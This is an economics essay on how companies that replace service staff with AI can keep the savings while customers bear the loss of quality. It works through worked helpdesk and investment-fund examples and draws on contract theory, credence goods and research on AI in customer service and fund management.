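# When AI saves the provider money and the customer bears the loss of quality

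## Who saves and who loses when AI replaces staff

Companies increasingly use AI for service work that employees used to do, such as answering customers' questions, researching investments or drafting legal documents. This usually lowers the company's costs, but it can also make the service better or worse, which mostly affects customers, who seldom had a say in the change. Economists have studied for decades how one party saves money while another bears the change in quality, in fields including insurance, car repair and privately run prisons, and much of their work also applies to AI.

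AI replacement of staff is still less common than the talk about it suggests. In a survey of 275 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner, only 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Those organisations cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce.

### A helpdesk moves from people to AI

A fictional broadband company serves 100,000 households, each paying $40 a month. Its helpdesk has fifty staff, who each cost the company $50,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million. The company buys an AI system for $500,000 a year, keeps ten staff for the calls the AI cannot finish, and lays off the other forty. The helpdesk now costs $1 million a year, and households still pay $40 a month.

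The company is the deployer, meaning the organisation that provides a service and decides whether people or AI do the work. Its saving is what it avoids spending each year by using AI instead of staff, which is $1.5 million after paying for the AI. The households are the customers, a term that covers anyone who receives a service, including a fund's investors and a hospital's patients.

Customers' losses take longer to add up because no invoice lists them. Suppose the households contact the helpdesk 300,000 times a year. In 240,000 of those cases the problem is simple, such as a forgotten password or a local outage, and the AI deals with it five minutes faster than a person did, which saves customers 20,000 hours in total. In the other 60,000, the customer explains the problem to the AI twice, asks for a person, waits for one of the ten remaining staff, and loses an extra hour. On balance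 customers lose 40,000 hours, or $800,000 if they value an hour at $20. In addition, 5,000 households act on a wrong answer, for instance about a cancellation fee, and lose $200 each, which adds $1 million.

The quality loss, meaning the yearly dollar value of what customers lose when the service gets worse, is therefore $1.8 million. The company gains $1.5 million while its customers lose $1.8 million. This involves no misconduct by anyone at the company. The finance department sees a smaller bill for the helpdesk, and nobody's accounts include the lost hours.

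The company could have shared the savings with its customers. Pass-through is the part of a cost or saving that reaches customers through the price (or, in an investment fund, through the fund's expenses), and in this case it is zero. Full pass-through would have cut each household's bill by $15 a year, which is less than the average quality loss of $18. A household that never calls the helpdesk would be $15 better off, while one that acted on a wrong answer would be at least $185 worse off.

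These results depend on the assumptions. If the AI gave half as many wrong answers, the quality loss would fall to $1.3 million, which is less than the saving. The switch would then create value overall, but customers would still bear the whole loss while the company kept the whole saving. A price cut could correct that unfairness, but it would not reduce the waste when the quality loss exceeds the saving.

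The forty people who lost their jobs bear a cost too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models what happens when people without wages buy less. In its model, a firm that automates in a market of ten equal firms loses only a tenth of the demand it destroys, so all of them automate too much. This loss of demand would occur even if the AI did the work perfectly, so it is a separate problem from a worse helpdesk.

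### Figures from actual deployers

The best-known case, at the Swedish pay-later firm Klarna, looks much better than the broadband company's, at least at first. Klarna (2024) announced that in its first month its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes, down from 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. Klarna expected $40 million of extra profit that year. If the company's own figures are right, there was little or no loss of quality, and customers gained along with Klarna. A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), also found that service became faster, with no significant overall change in quality.

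In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the push to cut costs had gone too far and had produced "lower quality". *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) reports that Klarna then began recruiting people again for disputes, complex cases and any customer who wants a human, and left routine questions to the AI. Yet Klarna's results for the first quarter of 2025 showed steady customer satisfaction and a service cost of $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because an average score can hold steady while the few hard cases get worse.

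The saving is also less certain than it looks, so a provider can lower quality and gain little. The newsletter Fintech Takes, citing the filing for Klarna's stock listing, noted that the firm's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Klarna's AI assistant launched in February 2024, after the larger of the two drops. Bloomberg's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026) reported a survey by the consultancy Bain in which the largest group, 40% of the companies measuring their savings from AI, had cut costs by 10% or less.

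### Moral hazard, noncontractible quality and credence goods

Moral hazard arises when one side takes a hidden action and the other bears the loss. It requires a conflict of interest and an action that the other side cannot observe. The textbook example, car insurance, appears in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain-language guide to the work of that year's economics laureates, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström. A driver with full cover has less reason to be careful, and the insurer cannot watch every careless act, so policies make the driver pay part of the damage. Holmstrom (1979) worked out the formal theory in *Moral hazard and observability*. Moral hazard is also common in services. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, mention the lawyer who overcharges on billable hours because the client cannot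 monitor them.

At the broadband company, the hidden action is a staffing decision and a few settings. A household using the chat window can't see how many staff are available to take over, or how persistent a problem must be before the AI transfers the conversation to one of them.

Sometimes the customer can see that quality has fallen and it makes no difference, because the quality is noncontractible. Noncontractible quality matters to the customer, but a contract cannot specify it or a court cannot verify it. Pacific Standard's *Three Ways This Year’s Nobel Prize Winners Have Helped Society* describes a private ambulance contractor that skimps on supplies or personnel and keeps the savings. A city can write a response time into the contract, but it will struggle to write in everything a good crew does after it arrives. Similarly, the broadband company can promise to answer within two minutes,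 but it can hardly promise that whoever answers will notice that a pensioner is on the wrong tariff.

The standard model of a provider that saves money by lowering quality comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), in which Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. In their model, the contractor can put effort into finding cost cuts that lower quality without breaching the contract. The government and the contractor can both observe the drop in quality, but neither can prove it to an outsider. The contractor cuts costs too far because it ignores the damage to quality. One of their examples, schools that replace expensive teachers with cheaper teachers' aides, is close to the AI case.

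Hart and colleagues assume in their model that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. They acknowledge that the opposite can happen, for example when a contractor fails to train prison guards, but they leave it out. The broadband company, with its $1.5 million saving and $1.8 million loss, is one of these excluded cases, so the waste there is worse than anything in their model.

Credence goods are services whose quality the customer cannot judge even after receiving them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts them with petrol, which is the same everywhere, clothes, which buyers can judge by looking, and wine, which they can judge after a glass. With a car repair, the owner may never know whether the car needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average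 person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a doctor's relative, which suggests that patients who could judge the advice had fewer operations.

Customers can judge only some of a helpdesk's work afterwards. They can tell whether their internet connection works again, but a household that paid a cancellation fee it did not owe may go on believing the fee was due. Similar worries apply to AI products sold directly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of AI legal assistants, whose users cannot easily anticipate how often the software will make something up.

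### Four conditions that let the deployer keep the saving

The broadband company keeps its $1.5 million and bears almost none of its customers' loss because its price does not fall with its costs, quality is hard to see, leaving is difficult, and compensation is unlikely. Removing any one of these conditions would shrink the problem, though how much depends on the others.

Price is the most familiar of the four. In a competitive market, a rival with the same AI should undercut the company until households receive the saving, but how far this happens is unclear. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated two competing firms whose software learns what to charge, then cut their costs. In the basic case, one firm lowered its price by 56% of the cost reduction and the other by 44%. The simulation tested only one size of cost cut, so it is weak evidence about broadband in particular.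 The little evidence from real firms is less encouraging. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reported a euro-area study in which heavy users of AI expected higher selling prices than non-users, by about 0.85 percentage points. Better quality or more power to set prices could explain the difference.

If the broadband company passed on half the saving, it would keep $750,000 and each household would get $7.50. The helpdesk would be no better, but a company that keeps less of each dollar it saves has less reason to make cuts that harm the service.

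If households could look up how often each provider's helpdesk gave a wrong answer, they would see that $40 a month with a bad helpdesk is a worse offer than $40 with a good one, and the company with the bad helpdesk would have to improve it or charge less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with a simple version of this remedy, the advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. Their main result is that sellers will choose prices that make honest service profitable if customers can verify what they received or if the law makes sellers liable for inadequate treatment, provided that customers are alike and getting a second opinion is expensive.

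Information about quality does little for customers who cannot act on it. A household in month three of a two-year contract, on a street with one cable, may know the provider's error rates but cannot easily switch. Hart and colleagues assume similar lock-in in their model, where the government has no other prison to use once the contract is running. Customers switch much more easily in the market for AI subscriptions. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that the major AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, with more switching whenever a big new model comes out. They expect customers to capture a large share of the gains as a result. These customers can also judge quality, because they use the product every day and can compare it with a rival's in an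 afternoon. Easy switching does not help customers who don't notice a mistake, such as a wrong fee.

The remaining remedy is compensation. A loss of $200 is too small to sue over, and the household would have to show that the AI's answer caused it. If the company had to refund all 5,000 households, its gain would fall from $1.5 million to $500,000, and it would have a good reason to send every question about fees to one of its ten people. It would still make the switch, because customers would still bear the $800,000 of lost time, and time spent arguing with a chatbot is much harder to claim for than a wrongful fee. Liability may still be the most reliable remedy when quality is hard to judge. In experimental markets with human buyers and sellers, Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that making sellers liable raised efficiency, while making their treatments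 verifiable did not.

### The same helpdesk inside the company

The same AI system could give better answers than the fifty people did, or the savings could fund lower bills. The problem is that when neither happens, the company makes the decision and its customers bear the loss. Contracts always leave gaps, and Hart's work on them is about who has the right to decide what they don't cover. A broadband contract doesn't settle who answers the helpdesk, so the company can replace its staff without households' approval. In the prison model, by contrast, a manager employed by the government needs its approval before cutting costs, so the side that would suffer can veto the cut.

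Now suppose the broadband company's helpdesk served its own employees, with the same AI, ten remaining people and error rate. The company would be paying its employees for the 40,000 lost hours, and when a wrong answer cost $200, it would pay that too. On those figures it would not make the switch as it stands. It would most likely leave forgotten passwords to the AI and keep more of its people for everything else.

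## The deployer's calculation

The broadband company would bear its own employees' losses in full, but it bears almost none of its customers' losses. Let S be the annual saving and L the annual quality loss, both in dollars, and let α, the returned share, be the fraction of L that the deployer bears. The returned share ranges from 0, when customers bear the whole loss, to 1, when the deployer does.

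A deployer that looks only at its own profit replaces its staff when S > αL. If customers count too, replacement is worthwhile only when S > L. Since α is at most 1, the deployer's test is easier to pass. The two tests agree when S > L, where replacement is better overall, and when S < αL, where keeping the staff is better. When αL < S < L, the deployer profits from a change that costs customers more than it saves.

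The broadband company is one of these cases, with α near zero. It would keep its staff only if α passed 0.83, its $1.5 million saving divided by the $1.8 million quality loss. Refunding households for every wrong answer would raise α only to about 0.56.

If AI improves the service, L is negative, and there is no conflict if AI is also cheaper. But if AI costs more, the same rule can prevent a worthwhile change. Suppose an AI system would cost $1 million a year more than the staff and give customers an extra $3 million of value. A deployer that captures a fifth of that value would gain only $600,000, so it would keep the staff.

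In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), an organisation gives a task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lowest risk-adjusted cost. The risks of AI are unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation, each weighted by the organisation's exposure. The adjustment is close to αL, and a mistake that hurts a customer but has no consequences for the organisation adds nothing to it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes the remainder, (1 − α)L, as a separate term for the consumer harm that firms' fines do not cover.

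The test S > L doesn't count losses to staff. If the people who lose their jobs find new ones that pay $1 million less in total, then $1 million of S comes from their lost pay. *The AI Layoff Trap* models a fall in demand from layoffs that leaves even the owners with less profit than they would earn if all firms limited their layoffs. So a replacement is wasteful if it fails the test, but it may still harm people whose losses aren't counted even if it passes.

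### A million contacts a year

A larger helpdesk might handle 1 million contacts a year. Staff cost $6 a contact and AI costs $1, so S is $5 million. The AI handles most contacts as well as the staff did, but 100,000 more of them fail, and each failure costs the customer $80 in wasted time and wrong charges, so L is $8 million. With α at 0.2, the deployer bears $1.6 million of the loss and still gains $3.4 million. Customers bear the other $6.4 million, which leaves the deployer and customers together $3 million worse off.

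For each extra failure, the deployer saves $50 and the customer loses $80, of which $16 comes back to the deployer as a cost. Because that share, α, is 0.2, the deployer will accept up to $5 of customer harm for every dollar it saves. Counting the customer's losses, the switch stops being worthwhile when the AI fails on an extra 6.25% of contacts, but the deployer keeps profiting until that figure reaches 31.25%.

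The deployer's decision changes when α exceeds 0.625, which is S divided by L. Below that point, raising α costs the deployer money without changing what it does. A rule that tripled the returned share to 0.6 would cost the deployer another $3.2 million a year, and the AI would still answer every contact.

This assumes that the deployer must automate everything or nothing, but it can usually sort the contacts and automate only some. Suppose 800,000 are simple, cost $4.50 each when staff handle them, and account for 10,000 of the extra failures. The other 200,000 are hard, cost $12 each, and account for 90,000.

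| Contacts | Saving (S) | Quality loss (L) | S − L | α at which the deployer keeps staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $2.8m | $0.8m | +$2.0m | never |
| Hard | $2.2m | $7.2m | −$5.0m | above 0.31 |
| All | $5.0m | $8.0m | −$3.0m | above 0.625 |

Automating the simple contacts creates $2 million of value, while automating the hard ones destroys $5 million. A returned share of 0.31 is enough to keep people on the hard contacts. That is half the share needed to stop the deployer from automating all contacts together. At a returned share of 0.2, the deployer automates both kinds.

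Real deployers adjust several settings at once. In *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a firm chooses how good to make its chatbot, how many live agents to employ and which problems those agents resolve. In the numerical example, each period a customer spends in service counts as 1.25 units of annoyance after a warm transfer, where the person who takes over usually knows what has happened so far, and as 2 after a cold transfer, where the customer typically starts again. A deployer can therefore change L without changing how often the AI fails, but it may have little reason to do so if α is small.

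### What makes up the returned share

Lost business is usually the largest part of α. Suppose 10,000 of the helpdesk's customers leave after a failure, and each would have brought in $100 a year of profit. The deployer then loses $1 million a year. Profit can be far less than what customers are billed, so a company with thin margins loses less when a customer leaves. Most of the lost profit goes to the rivals those customers join, so it adds little to the total loss.

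Compensation covers refunds, settlements and court awards. If 5,000 customers each recover their $80, the deployer pays another $400,000. Those customers had to notice the failure, blame the right party and take the trouble to claim, and the other 95,000 did not do all three.

The last $200,000 comes from contract penalties, such as service credits, which are payments or price cuts the provider owes when the service misses an agreed standard. Penalties apply only to what the contract measures. If it measures only response time, a helpdesk can answer every contact within the promised ten seconds, give 100,000 wrong answers and owe no penalty.

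The three sums total $1.6 million, or 0.2 of L. The saving shows up in the first month's accounts, while customers may leave over several years, so a manager with an annual budget can act as if α were lower than it is.

Raising α by contract has its own cost. *Will Privatization Reduce Costs?* (Lindqvist, 2008) models a private provider whose pay depends on an imperfect measure of quality. Bad luck can cut its pay even when it has worked hard, so a cautious provider charges extra for that risk. This charge grows with the square of the reward for quality, so doubling the reward quadruples the charge. In the model, private provision is always cheaper at low quality but can be more expensive at high quality.

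### Why a price cut doesn't settle the matter

Suppose the deployer shares its saving through lower prices. With α still at 0.2, the million-contact helpdesk looks like this:

| Pass-through | Deployer | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$3.4m | −$6.4m | −$3.0m |
| Half | +$0.9m | −$3.9m | −$3.0m |
| Full | −$1.6m | −$1.4m | −$3.0m |

Every dollar off the price moves from one column to the other, and the total stays at S − L.

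A price cut can still affect the deployer's decision if the customer gets it only when the deployer switches to AI. The deployer then compares the part of the saving it keeps with the part of the loss that comes back to it, and it makes no profit from switching once it has to pass on more than 68% of the saving. A price agreed beforehand doesn't affect the decision, because it only moves money between the two sides and the deployer still gains $3.4 million by replacing its staff.

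### How far a contractor cuts

In the prison model of Hart and colleagues, the contractor receives a fixed price and chooses how much effort e, measured in dollars, to put into cutting costs. The effort saves c(e) and lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to society. Each extra dollar of effort saves less than the one before, while the harm it adds stays the same or grows.

The best choice for both sides together is to keep going until one more dollar of effort produces exactly one dollar of saving after subtracting the harm:

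c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Here c′(e) is the extra saving from a little more effort and b′(e) is the extra harm. The contractor leaves b′(e) out, because the government bears the harm, and stops where

c′(e) = 1

Because each further bit of effort saves less, the contractor reaches this point later and cuts too much. The contract price only affects how the gains are divided, as it did at the helpdesk.

Hart and colleagues keep the functions general, but an example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that spending e on cost-cutting saves c(e) = 4√e and does harm b(e) = e, all in millions of dollars. The best level of spending is $1 million, which saves $4 million and does $1 million of harm, for a net gain of $2 million after subtracting the spending. The contractor spends $4 million instead, because that raises its own profit from cost-cutting from $3 million to $4 million. This saves $8 million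 and does $4 million of harm, so the net gain is zero even though the harm is only half the saving. The government's loss rises from $1 million to $4 million.

If a share α of the harm returns to the contractor, the contractor stops where c′(e) − αb′(e) = 1. With these numbers, an α of 0.2 recovers $1.1 million of the lost $2 million, and an α of 0.5 recovers almost $1.8 million. A small α helps here because the contractor can scale back gradually and gives up its most damaging cuts first. At the all-or-nothing helpdesk, an α below 0.625 had no effect. So a modest refund rule may do a lot of good where deployers can easily send some contacts to people, and very little where one system has to answer everything.

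The other half of the model favours the contractor. It can also put effort i into improving the service, which adds value β(i) after costs. The best level of effort is where β′(i) = 1. The contractor can't charge for an improvement that the contract doesn't mention, so it has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops where half of β′(i) equals 1, which is too little effort.

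A government employee who runs the prison does worse on this score. The employee needs approval for improvements as well as for cuts, and the government can carry out part of any idea with somebody else in the job. Hart and colleagues write λ for the part that needs the employee, who gets λ/2 of the gain from each idea. With λ below 1, the employee has less reason than the contractor to improve anything. Adding β(i) = 4√i to the earlier numbers, and setting λ at one half, gives these results in millions of dollars:

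| Who decides | Saving | Harm | Net gain from cuts | Net gain from improvements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Contractor | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Employee | 1.60 | 0.16 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 3.03 |

In this case, the damage from the contractor's cuts cancels the savings and the employee makes little effort, so the two produce almost the same net benefit. In the general model, the contractor's costs are always lower but its quality can be higher or lower, so we need studies of outsourced services to find out which is more common. Contracting is better when cuts do little damage, while public provision is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or the employee is hard to replace.

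Like a prison contractor, an AI deployer is free to cut costs, but it may lack the contractor's incentive to improve the service. A government is a single buyer that can see a better prison and negotiate a price for it. A hundred thousand households can't negotiate together over a chatbot that now answers in their language at three in the morning, so the deployer earns something from that improvement only if it can raise its price or attract new customers. AI may well improve service anyway, because the software that cuts costs is often faster too, but the deployer's incentives may have little to do with that improvement.

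The model also assumes that no outsider can verify costs, which rules out a contract that shares them. Dalen and Moen drop that assumption in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*. If the government shares the firm's costs, it also shares the savings, so the firm has less reason to cut quality. But the firm's manager then has less reason to be thrifty and spends more on perks. In their model, public ownership is still better when the temptation to cut quality is important.

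### The customer closest to leaving

A company with many customers faces a different problem, even when all of them can judge the service perfectly. In 1975 the economist Spence traced this problem to prices, which don't show what quality is worth to customers who are not about to leave.

The broadband company saves $15 a household, while the average household loses $18. Suppose the households closest to leaving are young people who rarely call the helpdesk and lose only $4 from the change. A $4 price cut keeps them. The households that call every month lose far more, but they stay because they value their connection so much. The company gains $11 a household and the average customer is $14 worse off, so their combined loss is $3 a household. The returned share is $4 out of $18, or 0.22, and its size depends entirely on the losses of people who hardly use the helpdesk.

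The company can also make the opposite error. If the households closest to leaving called constantly and lost $30 each, the company would keep its fifty staff even if the average loss were only $10, which would make AI the better choice. If all households were alike and each lost $18, the company would need an $18 price cut to save $15, so it wouldn't switch.

Ellison's *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the general form of this calculation. A monopolist raises quality until a further small increase would cost as much per customer as it is worth to the marginal customer, the one who is only just willing to buy. A planner would use the average value across all the customers served. The marginal and average values are the same when customers are identical. Ellison adds that a monopolist also serves fewer people, often those keenest to buy, which can raise its quality. Weyl's *A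 Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* finds the same bias towards marginal users in platforms that connect different groups.

Sibly's (2003) example of city water pressure, in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, seems especially close to a helpdesk. A household values high pressure partly because firefighters might need it one day, but that doesn't make the household use more water. Sibly shows that when customers value quality in this way, under common cost conditions a monopolist supplies less of it than is efficient. Access to a person may be similar. A customer can value knowing that someone will answer in an emergency but never call, so that value won't appear in the company's usage records.

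A company can partly avoid the problem by selling different grades of service, such as a cheap plan with AI support and an expensive one with human support. But Mussa and Rosen, in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, found that a monopolist with several grades almost always offers lower quality than competing sellers would. If the cheap plan's support were good, fewer customers would pay for the expensive one.

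### Would competition hand the saving to customers?

The obvious objection is that rivals will undercut the deployer, and customers can then decide for themselves whether lower prices make up for worse support. Many would accept that trade. If the million-contact helpdesk had caused a quality loss of $3 million instead of $8 million, passing on all the savings in lower prices would have left customers $2 million better off, and a rule that kept the human staff would have denied them that gain.

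Hart and colleagues accept this if customers buy directly and can judge quality, and if suppliers compete at every level of quality. A provider that lets quality slip then has to lower its price by the full value of the harm, so α is 1 in the terms used here. Hart and colleagues consider the assumption that customers can judge quality good for most goods, plausible for education and probably wrong for health.

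*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes an AI market in which suppliers of a generic service keep no undeserved saving. Many suppliers use a model to produce the service without a specialist team, and competition holds the price at cost. An established firm that knows its clients offers something better and charges more, because buyers will pay for the difference. This works only because buyers can tell the two services apart.

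Suppose customers of the million-contact helpdesk expect only $4 million of harm when the true figure is $8 million. Competition forces providers to pass on the whole $5 million saving in lower prices, so customers expect to be $1 million better off and move to the AI providers. They end up $3 million worse off. Competition has removed the deployer's profit but not the waste. A company that kept its staff would have to charge more and would lose its customers, so even an owner who cared about them would be under pressure to adopt AI. The outcome improves only if customers foresee more than 0.625 of the loss, the same threshold that applied to α.

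Experience corrects some of these mistakes. A customer who waits an hour for a person will remember it when the contract ends. Other errors are harder to learn from, because a single bad answer proves little. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) deals with organisations that buy AI from outside providers and can't tell whether a poor result was bad luck or the provider had quietly sent the request to a cheaper model. Paying for results doesn't necessarily fix this. If the client can leave at any time and does so after the first failure, the provider gets nothing at that point however good its model was, so it has no reason to run the expensive one. A deployer that buys its AI from an outside provider can therefore bear a loss of quality itself, as its customers do.

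Price competition can also weaken the incentive to maintain quality. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* shows that when firms that build products on AI models have to lower their prices, they earn less from each improvement and may spend less on adapting the model to its task. Lower margins also shrink the lost-business part of α, since each departing customer costs the company less. Easier switching increases it because more customers leave, and which effect is larger varies by market.

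*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, a Cato Institute article, argues for leaving markets alone, but it too assumes that consumers are fully informed of the risks. When consumers underestimate the risks, the law can supply the missing part of α. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* finds that under strict liability, where the producer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, competing firms choose the right level of safety and the right output. Firms with market power also choose the right level of safety but sell too little. If their power is great enough, a better rule is negligence, under which a careful firm pays nothing.

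Under strict liability, the deployer of the million-contact helpdesk would face $7.2 million in claims against a $2.2 million saving on the hard contacts, so it would leave those contacts to people. That depends on customers noticing the harm and claiming for it.

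## Fund fees: replacing analysts when investors bear the returns

An investment fund pools money from many investors, who own the fund, but a separate company, the manager, chooses the investments. The manager employs analysts to research companies and portfolio managers to decide what to buy. If the manager replaces the analysts with AI, it is the deployer and the investors are the customers. Nobody promised the investors a return, so they can't claim for a disappointing year as a helpdesk's customers might for a wrong charge. Nearly all of the returned share therefore has to come through the manager's fee.

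Most managers charge a fixed yearly percentage of the assets they manage. The fee is usually quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a 0.50% fee is 50 basis points. The manager pays its analysts, rent and software out of this money. The fee depends only on its rate and the size of the fund, so an investor's bill stays the same when the analysts leave. Unlike the broadband company's $40 a month, though, the fee falls a little when quality does, because lower returns leave the fund smaller.

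### A $10 billion fund

Suppose a fund holds $10 billion and charges 0.50% a year, which earns its manager $50 million. The manager replaces some of its analysts with AI and saves $5 million a year. If the AI's research is slightly worse and the fund's yearly return falls from 7% to 6.9%, investors lose about $10 million a year, twice what the manager saves.

The manager's fee income falls slowly. Lower returns leave the fund 0.10% smaller after a year. If investors also withdraw 2% of the assets for each percentage point of lost return, a drop of 0.10 points leads them to withdraw 0.2%. Each year the fund therefore falls another 0.3% below the size it would have been. Assuming for simplicity that it would have stayed at $10 billion, the manager earns $150,000 less in the first year and about $1.5 million less in the tenth. Over the ten years the manager loses about $8 million in fees and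 saves $50 million, while investors lose almost $100 million.

The returned share is therefore about 0.08, and the manager would keep its analysts only if it were above 0.5. For small losses of return, a simple formula gives the ten-year figure:

α ≈ 5.5 × f × (1 + k)

Here f is the fee rate, k is the percentage of assets that leaves for each point of lost return, and 5.5 is the average number of years of slippage over the ten years. With f at 0.005 and k at 2, α is 0.0825. The result doesn't depend on the size of the fund or the loss, because increasing either one raises the manager's loss and the investors' loss in the same proportion.

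With such a low returned share, a manager looking ten years ahead would profit from the switch as long as it cost investors less than about 0.6 points of return a year, which is $60 million, or twelve times the saving. Even a manager with a very long horizon has little reason to worry about a drop of 0.10 points, since its annual loss of fees would take about 35 years to reach the $5 million it saves each year.

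AI might also leave returns unchanged or improve them. The table shows what the same $5 million saving is worth to the manager in each case.

| Change in yearly return | Investors, per year | Manager's fees over ten years | Manager's total gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 points | −$50m | −$39m | +$11m |
| −0.10 points | −$10m | −$8m | +$42m |
| −0.05 points | −$5m | −$4m | +$46m |
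| None | $0 | $0 | +$50m |
| +0.10 points | +$10m | +$8m | +$58m |

The manager gains in every row, and prefers good research to bad only mildly. Replacing an AI system that costs investors $10 million a year with one that earns them $10 million a year is worth about $200 million to investors over ten years, but about $16 million to the manager. If the better system cost $2 million a year more, the manager would buy the worse one.

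### Whether investors would leave

The assumed 2% outflow may be too high for a fund whose returns fall slightly. In 1998 Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano found that investors in US share funds invest heavily in the previous year's best performers but leave the worst at a much lower rate. If nobody left over a drop of 0.10 points, the manager would lose less than $3 million in fees over ten years. If each point of lost return drove out 10% of the assets, it would lose $29 million and still come out $21 million ahead. The manager would do better by keeping its analysts only if each point drove out more than about 18% of the assets every year.

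Investors would also struggle to notice the drop. A fund that picks its own shares can beat or trail the market by several points in a year through luck. If that yearly difference has a standard deviation of 3 points, an investor would need about 3,600 years of results to be reasonably confident that a decline of 0.10 points was real, and 144 years for a decline of 0.50 points. The quality of a fund's research is therefore close to a credence good, even though investors can see its returns exactly.

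### What AI does to returns

None of this matters to investors if AI does the research as well as the analysts did. No study has compared funds before and after they replaced their analysts with AI, so the evidence is indirect. Two studies of US share funds come closest, and their findings seem to conflict.

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen tested how much of a fund manager's trading a computer could predict in *Mimicking Finance* (2026), using data on 1,706 actively managed funds from 1990 to 2023. For each holding, their model used eight quarters of information about the fund, the companies it held, the economy and the trades of similar funds to predict whether the manager would buy more, sell some or hold over the next quarter. Any change below 1% counted as a hold.

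The model was right 71% of the time on average, compared with 52% for always guessing a fund's most common action. It was an LSTM, a kind of neural network that dates from 1997, so current AI could probably predict more.

Holdings where the model wrongly predicted the manager's move returned 7.98% a year, against 7.07% where it predicted correctly. Over the following four quarters, the least predictable fifth of funds beat the most predictable fifth by 0.79 percentage points. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that fees for the predictable 71% are "very hard to justify", and concluded that the real skill is in the rest.

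These figures allow a rough estimate of what investors could lose. Suppose the predictable 71% of a fund earns 7.07% a year and the other 29% earns 7.98%, for an average of 7.33%. If the AI could reproduce only the predictable part, and the whole fund earned 7.07%, investors would lose about 0.26 points a year, or $26 million on a $10 billion fund. That is more than five times the saving, and the manager would still gain about $29 million over ten years. The estimate is crude because 71% of the trades is not 71% of the money and because it assumes that the analysts were responsible for all of the unpredictable trades.

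In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (2025), presented at a conference, Boston College finance professor Jonathan Reuter points out that predicting whether a manager will buy or sell is much easier than predicting how much and when. He compares this to being able to predict a colleague's presentation style but not copy it. He is also not convinced that unpredictable trades reflect skill or effort. For example, funds with frequent investor turnover may trade more predictably and earn less, and the study doesn't separate that from a lack of talent. A critique he requested from ChatGPT included a doubt about how much of the accuracy came from holdings the funds didn't trade. The 71% figure is therefore weak evidence that software could do managers' jobs, although it is good evidence that they follow habits.

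The other study tested whether software could do the job better. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes a simulation by Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues. They trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990, using 170 variables that any fund manager could have looked up. The model then adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 US share funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020, while keeping features such as each fund's risk level and number of holdings. It swapped shares it predicted would do badly for similar ones with better prospects, and moved money from the worst into an index fund, which tracks the market.

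The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The model's changes to their portfolios added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it outperformed 93% of managers. It did just as well when the researchers let it build its own portfolio almost from scratch. If AI research is that good, replacing analysts would improve quality, and investors would gain far more than the manager saves.

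But the simulation almost certainly overstates what a fund could earn today. In it, only one fund at a time had the tool, and one of the researchers, Suzie Noh, said that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. DeHaan also told Fortune (2025) that a firm can't simply start using the latest model in its work, especially in a regulated business.

DeHaan and his colleagues attribute managers' failure to capture the gains in the simulation to the cost of processing information, since a firm would have needed many more quantitative analysts to find them. The percentage fee may be another reason. An extra $17.1 million a quarter is about $68 million a year, and a manager charging a 0.50% fee would earn roughly $340,000 of that in the first year, plus fees on any new money the results attracted. According to Fortune, the average fund in the study charged only $3.6 million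 a quarter in total. A manager with that income could not have spent close to $17.1 million a quarter on better research, even though its investors would have been happy to pay for it.

Studies of funds that already use AI have more modest findings. Zhang (2024), in *Mutual Funds in the Age of AI*, measured how many AI specialists each fund company hired and found that funds that hired more of them outperformed those that hired none. Portfolio managers at these funds were about as likely to keep their jobs as elsewhere, so the funds seem to have added AI without replacing people. Huang and You (2026) warn that managers may spend less time on long-term analysis because AI makes short-term signals, such as next quarter's earnings, easier to find and quicker to profit from.

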